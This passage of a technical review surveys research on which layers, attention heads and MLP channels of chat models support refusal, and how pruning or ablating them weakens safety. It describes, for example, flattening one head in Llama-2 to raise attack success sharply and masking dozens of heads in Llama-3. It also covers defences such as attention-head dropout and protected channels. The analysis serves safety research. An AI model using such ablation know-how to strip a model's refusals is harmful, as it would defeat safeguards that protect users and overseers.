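Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, compared internal vectors without removing anything from the model. They put every request in the same template, so that the last token of the prompt, and its initial vector, were always the same. Any later difference at that position between harmful and normal requests had to come from the layers. Using 100 normal and 100 malicious questions, they measured the angle between these vectors at each layer, comparing random pairs of one normal and one malicious question with random pairs of two normal questions.

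In the first few layers, the two kinds of pair looked alike. Somewhere in the middle of the network, the mixed pairs began to diverge more, and the gap widened quickly before levelling off. All four chat models (Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini and gemma-2b-it) showed this pattern. The base versions of three of them, which had no safety training, showed no noticeable gap (Phi-3 has no public base version). Malicious questions also differ from normal ones in topic, but if topic alone had caused the gap, the base models should have shown it too.

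To find the boundaries of the safety layers more precisely, the team multiplied the weights of a range of layers by a constant close to 1 and counted refusals on 721 harmless questions that contain dangerous-sounding verbs. Without this change, Llama-2-7b-chat declined 169 of them. With the weights of layers 6 to 14 scaled up by 15%, it declined 297, more than with any other range they report for that model. Adding layer 5 to the range reduced the count to 189. A similar search placed the safety layers of Phi-3-mini at 11 to 15. The method uses over-refusal as a stand-in for refusal of harmful requests, and the effect of strengthening a layer doesn't establish what deleting it would do.

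In the same study, Li and colleagues copied the second half of the layers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the base version. The hybrid gave more logical answers than the base model, but it still couldn't refuse malicious questions. Late layers from a safety-trained model were therefore not enough to produce refusal when the earlier ones came from the base model.

The removal study and the vector study both cover Llama-2-7B, but the layer ranges they report overlap only at layer 6. The same disagreement appears within the paper by Zhao and colleagues. When they compared internal vectors for closely matched normal and harmful prompts, the vectors stayed similar through layer 10 and separated from layer 11 on, well after the layers their removal experiment identified. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the methods rather than from differences between models.

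### Copying safety-trained weights into a base model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took a third approach in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. They copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 28 layers each, and the other was a safety-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and its base model, with 32 each. They used only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, so any refusal by a hybrid model came from the copied weights. They read all the replies themselves.

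The main tests used at most 30 prompts per condition. A larger check on the RealSafe pair used 100 harmful prompts, and 100 benign ones chosen by a similar rule.

| Weights copied from RealSafe-R1-7B | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Benign prompts refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
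| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Attention weights in all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP weights in all layers | 61 | 33 |

MLP weights transferred far more refusal than attention weights did, and the smaller tests on the Llama pair showed the same pattern. Size may explain part of the difference, since the MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B have about four times as many parameters as the attention parts. Depth pruning removes both parts of a layer, so this distinction matters more for methods that prune within layers.

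Zong and colleagues then copied the MLP weights four layers at a time. They emphasize layers 8 to 11, which came first in all six of their searches for the most useful block. The lead was small on the 100-prompt test, where layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 produced 11. In two of the six searches, a secondary count of safe replies decided the order, because five of the seven blocks tied on refusals in one search and no block produced any in the other. Layers 8 to 11 hold one seventh of the copied MLP weights, and copying them alone produced about a fifth as many refusals as copying all seven blocks. The effect is therefore somewhat concentrated in these layers, but most of it required weights from other layers.

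The two pairs also differ in which half of the network transferred more refusals. In the RealSafe pair, it was the second half. In the Llama pair, the first half produced 18, 2 and 10 refusals on three sets of 30 prompts, while the second half produced 0, 2 and 0. Describing refusal as a mid-network function fits the Llama pair better than the RealSafe pair, in which the later layers clearly contributed.

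### Why the methods find different layers

To refuse, a model has to work out what the request is about, form a tendency to decline, and then write an apology instead of an answer. These steps can happen at different depths, and the three methods respond to different steps.

Suppose a user asks how to forge a prescription. Layer 5 might combine the meanings of "forge" and "prescription", layer 10 might pass a signal about harm to the last token, and several late layers might together turn that signal into "I'm sorry". Removing layer 5 could then stop the refusal because every later step depends on it, while removing any one of the late layers might have little effect because the others could still produce the apology. This example is hypothetical, but it would explain how a removal study could find that early layers matter for refusal and almost no late ones do.

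The vector comparison would detect something only at layer 10. Li and colleagues examined only the last token, but the words that make a request harmful come earlier in the prompt. The model may represent the harm at those earlier positions for several layers before attention carries that information to the last token.

Copying weights from a safety-trained model into its base model can reveal only what safety training changed. A base model can already identify a forged prescription as the topic of a request, so safety training might barely change the layers that do this. Copying those layers would then have no effect, even if the finished model couldn't refuse without them. Removing a layer tests whether it is necessary for refusal, so the results can easily differ from those of copying, which tests whether the layer's new weights are sufficient in a model that otherwise lacks safety training.

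Li and colleagues divide the whole network in a way that resembles the first part of this account. They propose that the first layers confirm the basic form of the sentence, the safety layers detect malicious intent, and the remaining layers analyse the meaning in depth. They base this partly on attention patterns, which focus on words such as "how" and "the" in the early layers and on the key phrases after the safety layers. The boundaries are probably less clean than this, because it is hard to see how a model could detect malicious intent before analysing meaning.

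### What this predicts for depth pruning

For each location above, the table gives the smallest cut that would remove any of the layers there, under the simple rule of deleting backwards from the next-to-last layer.

| Study | Model (number of layers) | Layers linked to refusal | Smallest cut that reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B (32) | 4 to 6 | 25 layers, 78% |
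| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral-7B (32) | 2 to 6 | 25 layers, 78% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat (32) | 6 to 14 | 17 layers, 53% |
| Li and colleagues | Phi-3-mini (32) | 11 to 15 | 16 layers, 50% |
| Zong and colleagues | RealSafe-R1-7B (28) | 8 to 11 | 16 layers, 57% |
| Zong and colleagues | Safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 8 to 11 | 20 layers, 63% |

The early layers found by Zhao and colleagues would survive almost any cut. The middle ones would survive if a quarter of the model's layers were removed, and would start to disappear at about half. By then, test accuracy would usually have dropped enough to reveal the damage. If chat models behave like the models Gromov and colleagues pruned, MMLU accuracy collapses in a Llama-2 model at about the point where the cut reaches layer 14, and in Mistral and Qwen models long before the cut reaches the middle.

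Block Influence and angular distance don't select layers strictly from the end, so they are more likely to remove middle layers, especially in models like Qwen, where some early layers resemble each other. The only way to know whether such a cut removes layers that support refusal is to compare the list of deleted layers with a map of the layers that support refusal in the same model.

The prediction from the table is hard to reconcile with the results of Dhoka and colleagues, who saw refusal fall in all four of their small models after cuts of 12.5% to 25%. Cuts of that size, made from the end, should leave every layer in the table in place. Their models were smaller and they used Block Influence, so they may have removed layers closer to the middle. But refusal could also fall with all the layers in the table intact. Without healing, deleting layers 23 to 30 doesn't change what layers 0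 to 22 compute from the prompt, so the vector that leaves layer 22 still contains whatever it did before about harm. Any loss of refusal must then happen between that vector and the written reply.

Some evidence suggests that the last layers matter for refusal. Elluru and colleagues decoded the intermediate vectors of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which has 40 layers, as if each were the final one. On harmful inputs, the probability of a refusal token rose from 0.05% at layer 12 to 1.4% at layer 16 and 19.6% by layer 37. On benign inputs, it stayed below 2.5% throughout. The attention heads and MLPs with the most influence on refusal were in layers 13 to 19, so the probability kept rising long after the components that seemed to drive it. Elluru and colleagues judge that the decision is largely settled by layer 27. Cutting a quarter of the layers from the end would begin at layer 29, after that point,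 but would still remove layers that make a refusal token more probable.

In a vision-language model with half its weights already set to zero by unstructured pruning, refusal didn't depend on the most influential components alone. Removing 30 of these components left about the same rate of genuine refusals as removing 30 random ones. This provides little direct evidence about depth pruning, but it is a reason not to treat any map of refusal as a complete list of the components a model needs to refuse.

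The copying experiment suggests that ordinary layer dropping could reduce refusal in RealSafe-R1-7B. Removing seven of its 28 layers near the end would delete layers 20 to 26. Copying the MLP weights of layers 20 to 23 alone had transferred 11 refusals out of 100, nearly as many as the strongest block. The pruned model might still refuse as often, though, if the remaining layers are enough.

Healing can also weaken refusal in a model that has kept all the relevant layers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their four chat models, with no layers removed, on ordinary harmless examples. The share of malicious questions the models answered rose by 25.5 percentage points on average. When they froze the safety layers during the same training, the rise was 3.5 points, and freezing other runs of layers didn't protect the models. Healing data that contains no refusals might therefore weaken refusal in a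 pruned model, and a developer would wrongly blame the missing layers.

### Could the scoring of benchmarks explain the gap?

Part of the gap may arise because refusals are measured in text the model generates, while MMLU answers are scored by the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. This would explain part of the gap only if removing layers damages text generation more than it damages the ranking of answers.

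Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested this on MMLU itself, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They removed layers at different depths and scored the model in three ways, two based on likelihoods and one on the answer the model generated. With likelihood scoring, accuracy fell mainly when they removed the earliest layers, but with generated answers it also fell substantially when they removed middle and deep layers. All three methods used the same benchmark, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the result. On GSM8K, which also requires a written solution, removing certain single layers of Qwen3-8B, including the last (layer 35), cut accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

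*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tracks individual questions that a model answered correctly before pruning, both by writing the answer and by picking it from a list. After pruning, the model often could no longer write the answer but still picked it from the list. A multiple-choice score counts such a question as fully retained.

Larger cuts show the same tendency across tasks, although these tasks differ in content as well as scoring. In *From LLMs to LRMs*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied four depth-pruning methods to an 8-billion-parameter chat model and then retrained it on its original instruction data. With 20% of the model removed, scores fell by an average of 10% on classification tasks, where the model chooses among given options, and by 23% on generation tasks. With 40% removed, the average losses were 25% and 56%.

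Likelihood scores can be misleading. One of their generation benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but they score it from the probabilities of listed answers. When ShortGPT removed 60% of the model, its TruthfulQA score went from 46.8 to 47.1, while its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 84 to zero. A safety benchmark scored from answer probabilities could look equally stable even if the model could not write a usable reply.

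The choice of healing data can create the same kind of gap. Ding and colleagues averaged the results of ShortGPT and SliceGPT, a width-pruning method, at a 20% cut. When they used C4 web text instead of the original instruction data, both to choose what to prune and to retrain, the classification average fell only from about 66% to 65%, but the score on a stricter version of HumanEval fell from about 66% to 6%. Gromov and colleagues also healed on C4, so a flat MMLU curve after such healing is weak evidence that a chat model still behaves like a chat model.

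Gromov and colleagues report two results that scoring alone doesn't explain. In the first, Llama-2-70B had to write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and its accuracy again stayed flat until they removed many layers. Writing many tokens was therefore not enough to expose the damage. However, the unpruned model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% in the usual one, so its accuracy had less room to fall before reaching the 25% expected from guessing. In the second, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, fell as soon as they removed any layers. The content of a task evidently matters as well as the scoring.

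Layer removal also harms some kinds of generated text more than others. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports tests removing one layer at a time from three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some removals sharply reduced performance in math and programming, but summaries of news articles stayed largely stable. Refusals may be more like summaries. Li and colleagues needed only the first four to eight tokens of a reply to tell whether a model was going to refuse, and a short stock phrase should survive damage that ruins a long calculation. If so, degraded text generation is a weaker explanation for a fall in refusal after light pruning than for a fall in math.

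Measures based on generated text become unreliable after a heavy cut. *ShortOPD* (2026) shows this in the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using Block Influence to choose which layers to remove. The model's text became steadily more repetitive as the number of missing layers rose to 12. From about 13 on, the text became incoherent strings of tokens, and measured repetition fell even though the model was in worse condition. A filter that discards only repetitive replies, as in the study by Azizi and colleagues, could therefore leave some of the most damaged text in the replies used to count refusals.

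SmolLM2 was the one small model whose safety score fell further than its knowledge score. The scoring explanation fits this result, because the model's instruction following, which also requires writing, fell about as far as its safety score. A stronger test would measure both refusal and knowledge by likelihood and by generated text on the same pruned model. If refusal fell further than knowledge on both measures, the benchmark would be unlikely to explain the difference.

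With Router-Tuning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unsafe replies rose sharply while accuracy on GSM8K held steady. Scoring can't explain this difference, because GSM8K is also scored on generated text. The training involved in Router-Tuning remains a possible cause.

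## How much does refusal depend on a few attention heads?

Disturbing a single attention head made one chat model answer most harmful requests. Deleting heads, as pruning does, has a much weaker effect until dozens are gone, and researchers chose the heads in those experiments for their link to refusal. It isn't known how often pruning would remove the same heads.

### What a head does and how to disable it

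An attention head moves information between tokens. For every token it computes a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors (128 numbers each in Llama-2-7B). It compares the query of token i with the keys of all tokens j up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

a(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √128)

The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by its slice of the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. In the request "How do I forge a prescription?", a head might give nine tenths of the last token's attention weight to "forge", which would carry information about that word to the position where the reply begins.

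Ablating a head means disabling it while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Most studies set the head's output to zero, which has the same effect as deleting it, because the head then adds nothing to the residual stream. An alternative is to make all its attention weights equal. In a ten-token prompt, the last token then gives every token a weight of one tenth, and the head adds an average of the whole prompt to the residual stream. Later layers therefore receive a wrong signal from the head instead of no signal.

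### One head in Llama-2

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) made the strongest claim for the importance of single heads. For each harmful prompt, they ranked the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat and flattened the attention of the top one. By their count, this changed 0.006% of the model's parameters. The average attack success rate (ASR) over three sets of prompts rose from 0.04 to 0.64. On Vicuna-7b-v1.5, another chat model built on Llama-2-7B, it rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

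They ranked heads by a score called Ships, which compares the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful prompt before and after ablation:

Ships = Σ p(t) log [ p(t) / p′(t) ]

The sum runs over every token t the model could write next, where p is the token's original probability and p′ is its probability after ablation. The score is zero if no probability changes. Zhou and colleagues reason that a safety-trained model nearly always begins a refusal here, so a large change probably means a shift towards answering. But the score measures only the size of the change, so a head whose ablation made the model write nonsense would also rank high.

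A second version of the score identifies heads that matter across many prompts. It collects the final-layer vectors for a set of harmful prompts, extracts their main patterns with singular value decomposition (SVD), and measures how far these patterns rotate when a head is ablated. A search then builds a group one head at a time, adding the head that increases the rotation most. Flattening a group of three raised the ASR to about 0.72. Flattening larger groups raised it less, partly because the model began to write nonsense, which the scoring rule counts as a failed attack. Most heads had almost no effect when flattened alone, and the most influential was head 26 in layer 2.

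The scoring rule is stricter than ordinary phrase matching. It counts replies as harmless if they contain any of a long list of phrases, including "However" and "illegal", or if they are very short or repetitive. This should exclude much of the garbled text that inflates the ASR in other studies. The rule doesn't test whether a reply helps, so a fluent answer based on a misreading of the request would still count as a successful attack.

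The prompt format also affected the result. The main experiments used a plain query-and-answer template instead of the format from Llama-2's safety training. With the official format and a short system prompt, the original model answered none of the harmful prompts, and the ablated model answered more than 30%. That is still a large loss of refusal from changing one head, though roughly half the figure from the main experiments.

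Zhou and colleagues found little damage on five capability tests, including BoolQ and WinoGrande, and concluded that the head mainly serves safety. All five tests ask the model to choose among given answers, so damage to the model's writing probably wouldn't show up in the scores.

Another of their experiments suggests that safety training didn't create the heads' role in refusal. They put the base model's attention weights into the chat model, and it stayed nearly as safe. This agrees with the copying experiment by Zong and colleagues, in which attention weights transferred far less refusal than MLP weights. A head can be needed for refusal because it picks out the important words in a request, even if it did so before the model learned to refuse.

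### Flattening a head compared with deleting it

In the same study, Zhou and colleagues repeated the ablation in a way much closer to pruning, by shrinking a head's value matrix almost to zero. This has nearly the same effect as setting the head's output to zero. The table gives the change in ASR for Llama-2-7b-chat on two sets of harmful prompts, Malicious Instruct and JailbreakBench, in that order.

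| Heads chosen | Method | 1 head | 3 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole set | Flattened | +0.63, +0.58 | +0.72, +0.68 | +0.66, +0.63 |
| Once for the whole set | Output near zero | +0.01, −0.01 | +0.02, −0.01 | +0.03, 0.00 |
| Separately for each prompt | Flattened | +0.66, +0.62 | +0.33, +0.39 | +0.56, +0.52 |
| Separately for each prompt | Output near zero | +0.07, +0.03 | +0.32, +0.41 | +0.28, +0.44 |

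The second row is the most relevant to compression, because a pruner deletes the same heads for every prompt. In that row, removing up to five heads had practically no effect on refusal. The large effect of a single head therefore came from corrupting its output, which no pruning method does.

The two ablation methods also ranked the heads differently, with little overlap between their top tens. A list of safety heads found by flattening is therefore a poor guide to which heads can't be removed without weakening refusal. The methods' effects differed less on Vicuna. Removing the output of one head chosen for the whole set raised the ASR by 0.11 on Malicious Instruct and 0.16 on JailbreakBench, while flattening raised it by 0.13 and 0.24. Vicuna's refusals may be easier to disrupt because it refused less reliably before ablation.

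### What happens when dozens of heads go

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, removed head outputs in much larger numbers. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 50 harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. For each prompt they scored every head by how much it wrote along the refusal direction r at the last token:

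s = |o · r| / ‖r‖

Here o is the head's output. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a head that pushes against refusal gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard towards it. They then masked the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and generated replies from the model.

Masking a moderate number of heads substantially increased the share of harmful replies. With 50 of its 1,024 heads masked, for example, Llama-3 wrote fluent step-by-step instructions in response to a request it had previously refused. With around 200 heads masked, replies became very short or incoherent.

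Qwen-7B-Chat failed differently. As more heads were removed, it began more of its replies with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by" and then repeated the request.

| Heads masked in Qwen-7B-Chat | Replies opening with this phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 0% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 150 | 36% |
| 200 | 46% |

Huang and colleagues interpret these replies as confusion rather than recovered safety. Phrase matching would count them as refusals because they contain an apology, and a judge looking for harmful content would rate them safe. By either measure, Qwen would seem to regain some safety as the damage got worse.

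Many of the same heads ranked near the top for every prompt. In Llama-2 they included heads 0 and 1 in layer 12 and heads 0 and 30 in layer 16, much later than the layer-2 head found by flattening. The depth at which refusal seems to arise depends on the method, as it does when whole layers are removed.

These results show that removing heads can end refusals in newer models as well as in Llama-2. They are weaker evidence that a few special heads are responsible, because Huang and colleagues don't report what happens when the same number of random heads are masked. Fifty heads are about 5% of the total in three of the models, and losing any 5% might weaken refusal somewhat.

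### Training refusal into more heads

Huang and colleagues also tried to make refusal less dependent on the top-ranked heads. Their method, attention head dropout, fine-tunes the model on its own replies to 256 harmful instructions. During training, it randomly switches off half of the heads in every layer, on average, and scales up the rest to keep the total output about the same. Since a different set is missing each time, the model can't rely on any small group of heads to produce a refusal. The training also includes ordinary instructions, with all heads left on, which help preserve the model's other abilities.

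After this training, the share of harmful replies rose much more gradually as the team masked the top-ranked heads, which they identified again for each retrained model. Four automated methods for getting around refusals also worked less often. Their success rates fell from between 38% and 100% before training to at most 2% in three of the models and up to 21% in Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

The models lost little capability. The largest drop across seven benchmarks was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on ARC, a set of school science questions. On OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, the share of benign prompts refused rose by 2 points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models, so the gain in safety didn't come from refusing everything.

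It is less clear how much of the gain came from the dropout, because the comparison is with the original models, which hadn't received the extra refusal training. Testing a version trained on the same examples with every head switched on would separate the two effects. Huang and colleagues also didn't test the retrained models under compression, though this training might help a model keep refusing after pruning removes some of its heads.

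### Ablations that changed little or nothing

Several experiments from 2026 found that refusal depends very little on particular heads. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) tested Mistral, Llama-3 and Gemma, using 39 to 50 refusals from each model. Zeroing up to 20 heads identified as critical for safety ended at most one of these refusals per model, and zeroing 20 other heads at random ended none. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) zeroed each of the 336 heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn and found no change in the refusal rate, although a check confirmed that this altered the model's next-token scores.

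Elluru and colleagues' comparison of influential and random components is closer to compression but gives less evidence about heads, because its 30 supposedly safety-critical components were whole attention and MLP modules of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, together with the connector between its vision and language parts. The test pruned half of the weights in the chosen components but left the components working. Genuine refusals fell from 39.0% to 32.5% when the supposedly critical components were pruned, and to an average of 32.6% for ten random sets of the same size.

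Pruning the other 51 components lowered genuine refusals further, to 27.7%, and made 12.6% of the replies incoherent. The comparison with random sets is weaker than it looks because each set contains 30 of the 81 components. If the random sets were drawn from all 81, each would have shared about 11 components with the critical set, which makes any difference harder to detect. The test could also miss a few important heads, because each module contains dozens.

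Two other studies found that removing targeted heads had more effect than removing random ones, but they measured signals inside the model. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) scored refusal with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. The score fell further after removing heads the paper had linked to refusal than after removing random heads. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals over missing knowledge with refusals over harm, and associated the refusal signal with a fairly small subset of heads. Removing the heads specific to knowledge refusals usually reduced the signal for those refusals more than removing random heads. The model's replies could still stay the same, because a weakened signal may still be strong enough to produce a refusal.

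The reported effects are larger for MLPs, where a small, well-chosen removal can eliminate refusal. *SafeEvo* (2026) zeroed about 10,000 selected entries in the MLPs of Llama-3-8B, and explicit refusals fell from 55% to zero. Zeroing the same number of random entries reduced them only to 38%.

### Why do the results conflict?

The results conflict mainly because researchers disable heads in different ways. In the table for Llama-2, flattening a head has an effect, but zeroing the same head has almost none, with the same model, prompts and scoring rule. The two null results on individual heads also come from zeroing, so they don't contradict the flattening result.

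Choosing heads separately for each prompt also affects the results. Each prompt gets a new search through 1,024 candidates, and the selected heads may matter only for that wording. When Zhou and colleagues removed the outputs of three heads chosen this way, the ASR rose by 0.32 to 0.41, compared with no more than 0.02 for three heads chosen once. Huang and colleagues also chose heads for each prompt, but their rankings were fairly consistent, so a fixed set might have had a similar effect in their experiment.

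A difference between model generations is a weaker explanation. The flattening result comes from Llama-2 and Vicuna, both released in 2023, and most of the null results come from later models. But removing the outputs of a few fixed heads had no effect on Llama-2 either, and masking 50 heads made the newer Llama-3 comply. Flattening single heads in Llama-3 or Qwen2.5 and counting refusals would show whether the older models lose refusal more easily than newer ones.

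When one head stops working, others may supply some of the missing signal. This effect, known as self-repair, could explain why a model still refuses after losing a few heads but not after losing 50. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of reasoning models, names self-repair as a limit on what ablation can achieve. Self-repair also fits the stronger effect of flattening, since a wrong signal may be harder to compensate for than a missing one.

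None of this proves that backup occurs in refusal. Several heads could carry the same signal all along, so the model would still refuse after losing one even if the others didn't change. Removing 50 heads could also damage the model's understanding of the request. To test for backup, researchers would have to remove one head and check whether the others then write more strongly along the refusal direction.

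Some heads also suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* identified such heads in reasoning models, and scaling down 3% of them brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. Removing a mix of heads that promote refusal and heads that suppress it could therefore leave the refusal rate unchanged, because the effects cancel out, or even raise it.

### Would a pruner remove these heads?

Ablation studies look for the heads that matter most to refusal, whereas pruning methods remove the heads that matter least to the model as a whole. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), an early study of head pruning, estimated how sensitive a model was to switching off each head, then removed heads in order of this estimate, lowest first. It used translation and sentence comparison as tests, so refusal did not affect the ranking. Newer scores, such as the one based on attention to the start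 of the text, also don't account for refusal.

A pruner also has to remove far more heads than most ablation studies do. One head of Llama-2-7B holds about 2.1 million parameters, or 0.03% of the model, so shrinking the model by 5% through head removal alone means removing about 160 heads. If they were chosen at random, each head would have a 16% chance of being removed, and a set of 50 refusal heads would lose about eight. The chance that all three heads in a particular group of three would be removed is about 0.4%.

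Pruning methods don't choose heads at random, so they could remove safety heads more or less often than random selection would. Heads that hardly affect benchmark scores are natural candidates for removal, and Zhou and colleagues report that their safety heads fit this description. But a head that picks out the important words in a harmful request may do the same for ordinary text, which would give it a high score for general importance. Finding heads that respond to harm isn't enough to isolate the parts critical for safety. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found that more than half of the heads in Llama-2-7B-chat could separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy.

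No published study appears to count how often head pruning removes the heads that ablation studies link to refusal. The closest work, *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025), pruned six vision-language models to 50% sparsity by setting individual weights to zero. It then used Ships to find the most safety-critical heads and restored a few of the deleted weights inside them. In Qwen2.5-VL, pruning raised the attack success rate from 1.9% to 14.5%, and restoring about two in every million of the pruned weights lowered it to 11.0%.

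Unstructured pruning had therefore damaged something in those heads that helps the model refuse. Restoring the selected weights recovered only about a quarter of the lost safety, though, so most of the damage probably lay elsewhere or needed a larger repair. On one of the two safety tests, restoring all the deleted weights in the same heads worked slightly less well than restoring only the selected ones.

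Models whose heads had higher total Ships scores also lost more safety, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across the six models. Six models are too few to establish a general pattern, especially as the two with the highest totals both belong to the Qwen family. The total measures how sensitive a model is to losing heads, so it doesn't show which heads the pruning damaged.

Checking whether a pruner removes the heads that matter for refusal wouldn't take much computing time. Zhou and colleagues estimate that their ranking takes about six hours on one graphics processor, compared with roughly 850 hours for generating full replies after each ablation. A developer could rank the heads by removing their outputs, compare the ranking with the list of heads the pruner removes, and then measure refusal in the pruned model. Even a large overlap wouldn't prove harm without that measurement, because the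 remaining heads might be enough to keep the model refusing.

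## What does removing channels do to refusal?

Removing channels can make a chat model answer prompts that it used to refuse, and the number of these prompts depends on which channels are removed. In one test on Llama-2-7B-chat, three ways of choosing the channels gave refusal rates between 32% and 57% at the same pruning ratio. The test didn't measure any other ability, so it can't show whether pruning reduces refusal more than capability. It is also weak evidence about small models such as Llama 3.2, whose developers pruned first and trained the model to refuse afterwards.

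### What a channel does

Most current models use a gated MLP, which computes each channel from two matrices and uses a third to write the result back. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, gives the formula as

h = (x W_up ⊙ SiLU(x W_gate)) W_down

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. Each channel gets one number from the up matrix and one from the gate matrix. It applies SiLU to the gate number, multiplies the result by the up number, and adds its own row of the down matrix, scaled by that product, to the residual stream.

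That row is fixed, so a channel always writes along the same line. If the row pointed along the refusal direction, the channel would push the model towards refusing whenever the product was positive. Zong and colleagues transferred far more refusal by copying MLP weights than by copying attention weights, which gives some reason to expect such channels to matter.

Deleting a channel removes one column of the gate matrix, the matching column of the up matrix and the matching row of the down matrix. If a pruner set only the gate column to zero, the channel's output would be zero for every prompt, and its other weights would take up memory without affecting anything. In Llama-3.2-1B, the residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide, so each channel has 6,144 parameters. Each layer has 8,192 channels.

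Some methods also narrow the residual stream by removing some of its entries, called embedding channels. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) narrowed the stream of Llama 3.1 8B from 4,096 to 3,072 entries. This removes a quarter of the entries from every direction in the stream, including any refusal direction.

### Choosing channels once or for each input

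Static pruning chooses the channels once and deletes them from the model file. Sreenivas and colleagues rank channels by the size of their outputs on 1,024 samples of text. Martra uses no text and ranks them by peak-to-peak magnitude, which is the spread between a channel's largest and smallest incoming weights in the gate matrix plus the same spread in the up matrix.

Dynamic pruning chooses which channels to remove while the model runs, for each prompt or batch of prompts. All the weights have to stay available, so it saves computation but not storage.

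It isn't clear whether static or dynamic pruning is safer. A channel that is active on harmful requests but barely active on ordinary text would score low on general calibration data, so static pruning would permanently delete it. Dynamic pruning could keep it, because its score would rise when a harmful request came in. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, argue that dynamic pruning is riskier because it keeps the parts that support safety only when the input activates them. Their experiments don't establish which is safer, because they don't include a static method that ranks channels by importance.

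### A test on three chat models

Patel and colleagues started from Probe Pruning, a dynamic method that picks a few influential tokens from the input and runs them a few layers ahead of the rest. It then scores each channel by its activity and by the size of the weights that carry its output forward. It blends these scores with stored ones from C4 web text, and runs the full input only through the channels with the highest scores.

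Their own version adds a safeguard that stores typical channel activity for harmful and benign prompts from WildJailbreak, the set of adversarial requests that Li and Harris also used. When the probe looks more like the harmful prompts, the method reserves places for the channels most active on those prompts and fills the rest by the usual score. (The printed formula for this comparison would turn the protection on for prompts that look benign, presumably a misprint.) At a pruning ratio of 0.3, a Llama-2-7B MLP keeps 7,706 of its 11,008 channels, and the safeguard reserves 3,302 of those places.

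The channels most active on harmful prompts may not be the ones that produce refusals. Some probably respond to the topic or to the elaborate wording of a jailbreak, and others are probably active on all text and would have survived pruning anyway. Because so many channels are reserved, the refusal channels are likely among them, but the experiment doesn't identify them.

The team tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT on WildJailbreak prompts they hadn't used for the stored activity. They pruned channels in the attention outputs and MLPs of every layer except the first six and last three, so a pruning ratio of 0.3 removes about 22% of these channels in the 32-layer Llama model. A trained classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or not. The table gives results at a ratio of 0.3, except for the toxicity results, which cover the whole range of ratios. A dash means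 the paper gives no number.

| Measure | Unpruned | Random pruning | Probe Pruning | With protected channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, Llama | – | 32% | 38% | 57% |
| Accuracy of refusal decisions, Llama | 100% | – | 62% | 74% |
| Accuracy of refusal decisions, Qwen | 100% | – | 82% | 86% |
| False acceptance rate, Llama | 0% | – | 31% | 25% |
| False acceptance rate, Qwen | 0% | – | 17% | 9% |
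| Toxicity, Llama | about 0.0075 | – | up to 0.044 | about 0.0075 |
| Toxicity, Qwen | – | – | up to 0.08 | below 0.02 |

Patel and colleagues describe the improvement in refusal as "up to 50%", which is a relative gain. That figure comes from Llama, the best of the three results, where the refusal rate rose from 38% to 57%, or 19 percentage points. The relative gain was 37% on what must be Qwen (the text mistakenly names Llama a second time) and 13% on Gemma.

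Accuracy here measures how often the pruned model's decisions to refuse or answer match those of the unpruned model, which scores 100% by definition. The false acceptance rate measures how often the pruned model answers a prompt that the unpruned model refuses. The paper's text gives somewhat different values from its table, such as an accuracy of 57.5% instead of 62.4% for Probe Pruning on Llama, but the protected version does better than the unprotected one in both.

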